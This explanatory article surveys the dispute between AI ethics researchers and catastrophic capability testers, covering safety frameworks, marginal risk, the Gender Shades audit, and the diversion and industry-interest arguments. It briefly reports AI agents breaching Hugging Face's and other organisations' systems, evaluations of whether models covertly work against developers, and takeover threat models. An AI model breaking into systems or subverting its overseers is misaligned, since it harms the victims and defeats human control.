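# Present Harms and Catastrophic Capability Testing: the Ethics Researchers' Critique and the Replies

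## What the tests measure, and what the critics want measured

AI developers and several government institutes test frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, for abilities that could contribute to mass harm. The usual examples are help with a biological weapon, help with a serious cyberattack, and autonomous action against instructions. These tests are called catastrophic capability evaluations. Many researchers who study fairness and accountability in AI object to the priority given to them. They point to harms that AI systems already cause or worsen, including discrimination, wrongful denial of services, sexual deepfakes, surveillance, exploitation of data workers, and damage to users' mental health. They argue that the search for hypothetical catastrophes takes attention, money and regulation away from these present harms, and that this serves the companies' interests.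 Safety researchers dispute both claims.

The two sides come from different research traditions. AI safety studies loss of control over advanced systems and their large-scale misuse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people as a threat to human survival. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into an engineering agenda that includes reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, has strongly influenced the field.

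AI ethics studies fairness, accountability and harm in systems already in use, and its main venues are the FAccT and AIES conferences. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use among the field's typical subjects. The field draws on critical theory and on the social study of science and technology. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the institutions around the system and the historical inequities in its data. Ethics researchers often propose remedies that are not technical, such as regulation or giving the people a system affects a say in its design.

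Many researchers don't fit clearly into either the safety or the ethics camp. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, 27% as purely safety and 22% as purely ethics. The mixed class is broad, because it includes anyone whose papers didn't all fall on one side. The two camps still seldom write papers together.

"Present" describes timing and "catastrophic" describes size, so they are not strict opposites either. Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, wants to drop the older contrast between near-term and long-term problems because many leading experts think the decisive advances may come within years. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts how OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The breach was both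 a present harm with an identifiable victim and a small instance of what the capability testers worry about.

### How a catastrophic capability evaluation works

The procedure is easiest to follow through one example, the biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might do what, by which route, and with what result. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the threat model for its "High" level in biology, a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, creates a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" level covers an expert who develops a dangerous new agent with the model's help, or a model that carries out the whole process through laboratory equipment with no human involved.

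Testers can't run that scenario, so they build a proxy, a harmless task that draws on the same knowledge or skill. OpenAI's experts wrote questions on the sensitive information a weapon maker would need at five stages, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Other testers arrange their proxies in tiers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which relies partly on Meta's tests, covers knowledge and experimental design separately, at several levels of expertise. It also separates medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill from high-impact weapons in the hands of highly skilled people.

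A proxy test is stronger evidence the more closely it resembles the real task, and some proxies resemble it very little. Beam's developer used multiple-choice questions to gauge the model's knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, and conceded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a high score does not by itself demonstrate the ability to make such weapons.

Testing also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. A model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software the company has. If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the model, which anyone could then retrain), testers should also try retraining it for the task. Even so,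 OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports biology tests done with little elicitation, in which models already performed close to the threshold it had set, and infers that more thorough elicitation might have carried them over it.

Testers next compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests in advance. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that further investigation is needed, which may include experts attacking the model by hand or laboratory studies with human participants. The most direct evidence comes from an uplift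 study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. In the simplest design, one group uses the model, a comparable group uses ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the uplift is the difference in their performance.

Still, the verdict does not follow automatically from the test results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

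If a model is judged to be at the High level, OpenAI's policy requires the company to train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse, limit access to trusted users, and secure the model against theft before release. At the Critical level, the policy also requires safeguards during development, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate standards. An advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company began to redraft the policy that summer.

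### Frameworks, thresholds and marginal risk

A document like OpenAI's is called a frontier safety framework. It is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues say a good framework covers how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible for the decisions. Its core is a set of if-then rules: if a measure of danger reaches a stated level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the company pauses.

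In practice, companies' policies are looser than that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies also define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would be expected to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues scored how clearly each company had stated the amount of risk it would accept, and no company reached 25%. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions.

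The frameworks now have legal weight, whether or not they are vague. Developers can use them to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

Most of these policies lean on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Anterola and colleagues give it a simple form. For each route to harm, they multiply three quantities:

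expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this for a world with the AI model and a world without it, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences over all routes. In an invented example, criminals without AI make 100 attempts a year at some attack, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs $50 million, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. With the model they make 120 attempts and two in a hundred succeed, so the expected harm is $120 million and the model's marginal risk is $70 million a year. Anterola and colleagues could estimate rough figures for cyberattacks, though they assumed many of the inputs. They judged the evidence on biology too thin to support any number.

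The result depends heavily on which world "without the model" the tester uses for comparison. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Beam's developer used a comparable open-weight model, which anybody can download, as its baseline. It cited an uplift trial that showed no gain over that model and called Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial". The same model could correctly be found to add a lot to the tools of 2021 and nothing to an open-weight model released last month. But if the baseline is updated as new models come out, each one looks harmless as long as its competitors are equally dangerous. OpenAI's policy also lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and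 remains more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues think such clauses could let standards fall across the whole industry.

### Auditing a present harm

The best-known audit in the ethics tradition, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard photo collection for testing face analysis and 86.2% of another, so a good average score could hide poor results for darker-skinned people.

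Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The researchers labelled each person as a man or a woman by name, title and appearance, and used only these two classes because the products did. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates in per cent:

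| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The last column shows what a seller might have advertised. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the collection and accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so skin type alone does not explain the pattern. Photograph quality does not fully explain it either. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting. Microsoft's classifier labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman in that set correctly but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

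A capability evaluation aims to show what a model could do, and an audit aims to show what a system did to people. But an audit may measure only a system's errors, not the harm they cause. Gender Shades measured errors on portraits of members of parliament collected for the test, and those errors did not harm the people pictured. The harm comes later, when a police force or an employer acts on a wrong output, and establishing that harm requires a study of actual use. Buolamwini and Gebru cite one such study, a year-long investigation across 100 US police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches.

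The sharper differences are in method. A capability tester removes the model's refusals and pushes it as hard as a determined attacker would, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products as any customer would get them. A marginal-risk test compares a world with the model to a world without it, while an audit of this type compares results across groups of people. All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM could not have defended its classifier by pointing out that Face++ was nearly as bad, though that might have been a defence under a marginal-risk test with competing products as the baseline.

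Gender Shades also had no threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to report performance for each group and work to close the gaps. They added that accountability must include consent and redress, which their study did not cover. Critics of catastrophic testing generally want similar things measured: who bears the errors of a product on the market, whether those people agreed to its use, and what they can do about it.

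### Who runs the tests

Developers run most catastrophic capability evaluations on their own models, before release and increasingly during development. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test frontier models. Independent evaluators mostly work by agreement with the developer. OpenAI's 2025 policy provides for outside capability testing when the company decides a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. ITPro reports that OpenAI has gone further under political pressure after the Hugging Face breach, signing agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Most of that work examines whether the models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers.

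A wider range of people audit present harms. Academics do many of the audits. Journalists at ProPublica published a well-known one in 2016, on software that US courts used to predict who would reoffend. The US standards agency NIST compared gender classifiers before Buolamwini and Gebru did in Gender Shades, and found that nine algorithms did between 1.8% and 12.5% worse on women's faces than on men's. Industry researchers also take part. Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when Gender Shades appeared, and the paper faulted Microsoft's classifier among others.

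Outside evaluators and auditors are both limited by access. An evaluator who wants a version of a frontier model without its refusals has to get it from the developer. An auditor can test only products that are publicly sold, though this requires no permission. Gender Shades left out Google, for example, because the company had no publicly available gender classifier in the spring of 2017.

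## The argument that catastrophic testing diverts effort from present harms

The critics' first complaint, that the search for catastrophe comes at the expense of work on present harms, is the diversion argument. Papers often call it the distraction argument, though it covers budgets and laws as well as attention. Critics seldom write it out in full, but their statements since 2023 contain six premises:

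1. Attention, money, legislative time and skilled staff are finite.
2. Work on catastrophic capabilities, including testing for them, takes some of these resources from work on present harms.
3. The evidence for present harms is better than the evidence for AI catastrophes.
4. Present harms are easier to act on.
5. Present harms fall mostly on people with little power.
6. When problems compete for the same resources, people should put the well-evidenced and solvable ones first, especially when the victims have little power.

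The critics conclude that governments, funders and AI companies should move effort from catastrophic capabilities to present harms.

Premises 1 to 5 are empirical, so evidence could confirm or refute them. Premise 6 is moral, and measurement cannot settle how a certain but limited harm compares with an uncertain and enormous one, or whether the victims' lack of power strengthens their claim. The conclusion depends most heavily on premise 2, that one kind of work takes resources from the other, which does not follow merely from resources being finite. A biosecurity agency that pays for tests on a new model might otherwise have spent the money on vaccines, in which case the tests took nothing from audits of hiring software.

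### The open letters of 2023

Two open letters gave the critics a large audience. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote Gender Shades, had written the paper with the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell all objected to the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some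 of us don't have," she said.

Her remark sums up the moral side of the argument. Someone who expects a biased system to harm them cannot treat the problem as one that can wait.

Gebru and her co-authors published a fuller reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, naming the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, which they had recommended in 2021. But they objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they traced to longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in present moral decisions.

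Part of their objection does not depend on limited resources. People who believe a chatbot has a mind trust its output too readily, and they may blame the machine for what its makers did. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out. They also wanted the people AI affects to have a say, including immigrants at automated borders, workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs, artists and gig workers.

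The second letter was a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others (Goudarzi 2023).

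The critics were answering claims about superintelligence and extinction, and neither letter's central demand was for capability tests. Turning their answer into an objection to testing is a further step, though a natural one, since two of the signatories, Altman and Hassabis, run companies that now carry out such tests. But a test of whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen concerns a much smaller and more definite danger than extinction, so an argument against the extinction claims may not apply to the test.

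### Why making everything a priority does not solve the problem

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the extinction statement, gives the most careful defence of the idea that effort is finite. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three academics in Montreal and a vice president at Google, point out that governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Many people who warn of extinction also want action on immediate harms, so they ask why everyone can't simply agree that all of it is a priority. They answer that attention is finite too, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. When prominent people call a subject urgent, others turn to it and public debate settles on it.

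Richards and colleagues compare the risk of extinction from AI with the risk from asteroids. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, and asteroids have caused great destruction before. Governments still spend little on deflecting them, because a strike is improbable and a major programme would take money from problems such as climate change. Richards and colleagues want extinction from AI to be treated similarly, with some research but not as a global priority. The comparison supports their view only if a catastrophe caused by AI is also very improbable, which is the point in dispute.

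They add that rules designed for one danger can get in the way of rules for another. Restricting the open release of models and training data might help prevent an autonomous system from escaping human control, but it might also make AI systems less transparent and help large companies keep a monopoly. This claim is stronger than the diversion argument, because more money would not remove the conflict. Such a restriction would hinder an auditor who wants to inspect a model's training data, however well funded the audit is.

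A defender of catastrophic testing might answer that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite harm. Richards and colleagues reply that nobody sets priorities this way. If AI researchers accepted the reasoning, they would stop all AI research at once, but most of them continue their work.

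The reply succeeds against arguments that treat extinction as an infinite loss, but the case for caution does not need that assumption. Suppose extinction counts as eight billion deaths. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and at one in a hundred it is 80 million. The ranking then depends on the probability of extinction, so Richards and colleagues have to show that this probability is very low.

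Richards and colleagues list what a hostile superintelligence would need. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a system that killed everyone would destroy its own support unless machines already ran the mines, factories, power plants and shipping. To kill people directly, it would need something like autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call such conditions checkpoints, because people would see them coming and could step in. They conclude that people would lose little by waiting.

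However, a checkpoint is useful only if somebody is watching for it, which is roughly what capability testers do. The fully automated weapon maker in OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology is quite a good example of one. Read this way, the argument counts against giving extinction the top place in public debate, but it also gives a reason to keep some of the tests.

### Evidence, remedies and victims

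The claim that present harms are better evidenced is the easiest to defend. Gender Shades tested products on sale, whereas a biological capability test must rely on a proxy. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company Adaption, made this point in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* in September 2026, when she asked why the debate centred on one future event instead of the evidence. She recalled that Altman had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, and said that the many models released since had not proved him right.

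GPT-2 shows that one warning was premature, but it is much weaker evidence about far more capable models. Only harms that have already happened leave victims and records, so evidence of a future catastrophe would be thin whether or not the danger is real. Thin evidence can still matter for priorities, because a regulator who can't describe a harm precisely will struggle to write a rule against it.

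Richards and colleagues use manipulation to show why present harms are easier to act on. Scammers already use AI to deceive people, and societies know roughly how to respond. They can teach people to recognise the tricks and build software that detects them, as they did with fraudulent email. Richards and colleagues think that guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate its makers may be interesting but yields no concrete rule or safeguard. The contrast is weaker for capability testing, because developers can apply the safeguards in their own policies without imagining a superintelligence.

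Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, is most concerned with who gets hurt. UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarises the argument she and her colleagues made in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The present harms they list include racial and gender discrimination, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the exploitation of workers, especially in poorer countries. Jecker says that most people in the technology industry need not worry about being denied a job, a bank loan or parole because of a biased algorithm. The industry's leaders are overwhelmingly white men without disabilities, and she thinks their position shapes which dangers they notice.

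If present harms fall on people who already have less, the moral premise gives those harms extra weight. Jecker's point about who sets the agenda also bears on the evidence, because a group that rarely suffers a harm may underrate how common it is. She and her colleagues support her point about the agenda with a Stanford analysis that found AI ethics scholarship shifting from academic authors towards those with industry ties. The analysis does not show whether these authors write more about catastrophe. A catastrophe could also fall unequally, since an engineered epidemic could hit people with the worst health care hardest.

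Jecker and her colleagues think talk of disaster also draws attention away from what AI can do well, such as helping radiologists pick out high-risk patients. Few of the other critics say this, and some would resist it because they see inflated claims about AI's abilities as part of the problem.

### Hypothetical weapons and military systems already in use

Most versions of the diversion argument contrast weapons and extinction with civil injustices such as biased lending. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the focus on hypothetical weapons has drawn attention away from AI's role in actual warfare. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West wrote the paper at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and Meredith Whittaker at Signal, the messaging service.

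Khlaaf and colleagues say that policy has fixed on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the usual subject of catastrophic misuse tests. Meanwhile, they say, armies already use AI with lethal results for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the work of watching an area and finding people and things to attack.

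Khlaaf and colleagues trace the oversight to rules prompted by fear of CBRN weapons. A US executive order of October 2023, then in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues say almost no existing model reached these thresholds, so armed forces could use the models then available, or a small model built for one military task, without triggering a report. They also argue that computing power is not a good measure of capability, because developers have matched large models with much less of it.

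Khlaaf and colleagues also criticise the policy of keeping a model's weights secret. An attacker who can only send queries to a model may still recover some of its training data and parameters, or train a copy on its answers, so they conclude that debate about publishing weights is futile. That conclusion is too strong, because one study they cite is about stealing only part of a commercial model, which gives an attacker less than the full weights would.

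Their stronger point concerns personal data, which the rules mostly left alone. It goes in steps:

- Companies train commercial models on information about civilians, which they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers.
- Information that helps an advertiser find a customer can also help an army or a police force find a person.
- A model trained on the information may reveal it, or draw conclusions from it, for anyone who has access.
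- Developers have no reliable way to prevent this. Some techniques for making a model forget a piece of data even help attackers reconstruct it.

Khlaaf and colleagues cite a case in which someone combined a commercial face recognition service with a language model to infer strangers' names and jobs. They argue that policymakers should treat personal data in training sets as a proliferation risk, much as they treat information about pathogens.

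Khlaaf and colleagues take their evidence from war mainly from Gaza, where the Israeli military used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They say these systems relied on personal data, made error-prone predictions and contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. They acknowledge that none of the three was a foundation model, a general-purpose model of the kind that catastrophic capability evaluations examine. For foundation models, much of their evidence in 2024 was proposals and sales material. Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the US military as a battlefield tool. The contractor Primer Technologies advertised automatic targeting reports drawn from public sources, which are notorious for misinformation. The paper therefore showed that AI targeting was already killing people and that companies wanted general-purpose models used in war, but it offered less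 evidence of their use in combat.

WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) covers reports that the US military used Anthropic's AI services in its air attack on Iran, one day after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over its terms of use. Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that launch attacks without human oversight. As WBUR describes them, these restrictions would not stop an army from using a model to help people choose targets abroad, which is close to what Khlaaf and colleagues had warned about. But the dispute was very public, which made it hard to say that nobody was discussing military use.

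Unlike the general diversion argument, this version doesn't depend on money and attention being fixed. It depends only on officials and companies defining dangerous capability too narrowly, so that a model's help with a bomb plan counts but its help with a target list doesn't. To fill the gap, Khlaaf and colleagues propose limits on personal data in training sets and full records of the data and labour that go into military systems, rather than a new capability test. They also suggest that governments may need to keep those systems separate from commercial models.

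### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. By the simple calculation above, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives. Richards and colleagues had relied on the danger being remote, but people inside a leading company now said it was not.

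The critics replied by asking why these people's estimates should count for so much. An essay in Prospect calls it dismaying that so few commentators examined where the claims came from, and traces similar predictions back through years of books and speeches. Bender also objects there to how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. She says industry insiders get a credulous hearing whether they praise AI or fear it, while critics are labelled sceptics. She wants many kinds of expertise to counterbalance the power of technology companies.

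Bender's complaint is partly fair, since building a system does not make someone an authority on its social effects. It is less persuasive about what the newest models can do, because the developers' staff see evidence that outsiders do not. Forecasting extinction is a separate matter, and nobody has a track record in it.

In a CNN interview with Paula Newton, summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru said that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between states pushes discrimination, opaque decisions and corporate power into the background. She worries partly that once national security becomes the only way to discuss AI, officials can take decisions about it out of public debate, and citizens are treated as people to protect, with no part in deciding. This criticism applies to catastrophic capability testing in a way it did not to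 Gender Shades, because testers have good reason to keep the details of a biological weapons test secret.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, applied the diversion argument to regulation. *Prospect* quotes his warning that if people "build regulations around a future fantasy" they will neglect "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". Lawmakers can check whether a rule works if it covers a system that hospitals or banks already use, but they have to guess at both the danger and the remedy if nobody has built the system yet.

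*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an article in *The Nation*, brought the argument back to Gaza. It relies on a 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that Lavender drew up the army's kill lists early in the war. He also reported that the army regularly bombed the people on those lists at home, usually at night with their families present, and used Where's Daddy to track when they arrived. The article argues that these systems did what their operators wanted. Much catastrophic testing looks for models that evade human control or help criminals. A test of whether a model obeys its operators would not flag an army's use of an obedient system to kill civilians.

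### Denying the danger or disputing its rank

The critics agree that present harms get too little attention, but they disagree about whether catastrophic dangers are real. Gebru is among the most dismissive. The 2023 reply she co-wrote called the digital minds "imaginary", and in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) she called extinction claims overblown. She would rather discuss "faulty, unreliable systems" and the liability that companies face under existing law. Hooker says that extinction "isn't a credible risk", but she accepts that AI carries serious risks and wants a precise conversation about safety.

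Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely but possible, say that some research on it should continue, and accept that misuse of less capable AI could kill very large numbers of people. *Prospect*'s essayist rejects the extinction story but lists help with biological weapons among the dangers of AI, while doubting that it would be easy in practice. Jecker and her colleagues object to the balance of the debate. Jecker says that society considers the harm that threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change do today when it weighs them, and she wants AI treated the same way.

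These differences matter for testing. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to fund any test of it, while someone who thinks it is real but overrated should want a smaller programme, or one that concentrates on likelier dangers such as cyberattacks and help with known pathogens. Even rejecting the risk of extinction entirely would not undermine the case for most current tests, because OpenAI counts a harm as severe once it causes thousands of deaths, and a model could contribute to that without being superintelligent.

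A writer in *The Nation* makes the diversion argument while accepting that AI is dangerous. The article says that the researchers' fears "can't be completely dismissed as fearmongering" and calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. It recommends nationalising the AI companies, building an international system against proliferation, and punishing people who use AI to commit war crimes. Inspectors in such a system would need a way to find out which models were dangerous.

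## The argument that catastrophic framing serves the companies

The critics' second complaint, the industry-interest argument, is that AI companies benefit when the public thinks of AI mainly as a possible catastrophe, because the fear advertises their products' power and draws attention away from what those products already do. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument early, in a Scientific American piece criticizing the 2023 extinction statement that hundreds of industry leaders had signed. They wrote that "end-of-days hype" surrounds many AI firms, while the firms' technology already enables wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care.

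Critics often run four claims together here, and each needs its own evidence.

| How the framing could help companies | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product's power | Buyers or investors pay more after warnings, or company documents show that someone planned the warnings as publicity |
| Talk of future danger draws scrutiny away from present liability for copyright, labour and discrimination | Officials drop or delay work on those subjects and take up catastrophe instead |
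| Officials come to depend on the companies as experts | Company staff dominate hearings or draft the rules, while outsiders who know as much get no hearing |
| Laws cover only catastrophes and leave everyday products alone | Companies back catastrophe laws and fight laws on present harms, or the first kind of law displaces the second |

### Warnings as advertising

Griffin wrote *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* in response to the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had warned that the world was in peril. Griffin calls panic about AI a marketing tactic. On this view, a company that says its system might kill everyone is advertising the system's power, and can then ask for money and lighter rules to build a benevolent one. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* raises the suspicion that predictions of doom help to inflate the companies'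 value before they sell shares to the public. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the warnings of autumn 2026, denied that such predictions were a "marketing stunt".

People can also advertise a product without working for the company or wanting to help it. Some technology writers use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about what its product can do. In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, Karpf warns that speculation about a technology's effects can become criti-hype, because it treats AI as a natural force, like a hurricane, and assumes that the product works as intended. He thinks that is a large assumption about an industry that rewards charisma and a good slide deck.

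Catastrophic capability tests could serve as advertising too. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it was also telling customers that Astra was very good at cybersecurity. But a reassuring result can be just as useful. Beam's developer called the model's contribution to biological weapons "immaterial", and a model that adds little danger needs few safeguards. If companies can profit from either result, the fact that a company profited doesn't show that it ran the test for that reason.

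Griffin cites no company document or sales figure, so his case rests on how well a commercial motive explains the warnings. Alex Kantrowitz, in the newsletter Big Technology, thinks it explains them badly. Politicians answered the warnings from Anthropic's researchers with calls for hearings and pauses, when Anthropic and OpenAI needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare their share sales. If this was marketing, he writes, it was "a massive failure". Polling gives his view some support, since few sellers would want their product seen as a threat to humanity's survival. The Nation cites the data scientist David Shor, who found that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose such a threat.

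Kantrowitz's reply works best for the employees who spoke out in 2026 and less well for chief executives in 2023, when a shutdown was a more distant prospect. In *Talk of AI Dangers Overlooks Current Harms*, a comment on the extinction statement, the consultancy CCS Insight recalls that Sam Altman had also talked about pulling OpenAI out of the EU because of its regulation, and took this back days later. The consultancy thinks the threat to leave and the comparison with nuclear war make each other hard to believe. Altman could have believed the comparison and still thought the EU's rules were bad, so the episode doesn't prove he was insincere. But it shows that an executive can give general warnings without accepting any particular rule.

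### What the training pauses cost

A company's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements are, provided the actions involve sacrifices that an insincere company would not make. OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models is the obvious example. It followed a series of incidents in which the company's agents got into other organisations' systems. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a blog post sceptical of the warnings, reports that OpenAI also moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power to safety monitoring.

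Pausing is a sacrifice for a company that competes on new models, and OpenAI gave up some time and computing power. However, the post also points out that GPT-6 and OpenAI's other commercial products kept running, so the company kept its income. It quotes Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, as saying that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot" by falling far behind the frontier.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be financial, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending their investors' money so fast. If they are right, a pause costs the company little, since training less saves money, and is weak evidence of its sincerity. How a pause ends might help settle the question. If a company resumed training as soon as it had raised more money, without adding any safeguards,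 that would support Wimbish and Dayen. If it had the money and still waited until its controls were better, that would count against them.

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company that calls its own products dangerous makes it easier for officials to order another suspension. This is probably a better argument than OpenAI's pause against the claim that such warnings are advertising, because a company cannot limit the damage from a suspension that somebody else controls.

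### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Public hearings are a good place to look for the next two effects, the loss of interest in present liability and the dependence on company experts. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach listed the witnesses by affiliation, then sorted passages of about three lines into themes to find ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

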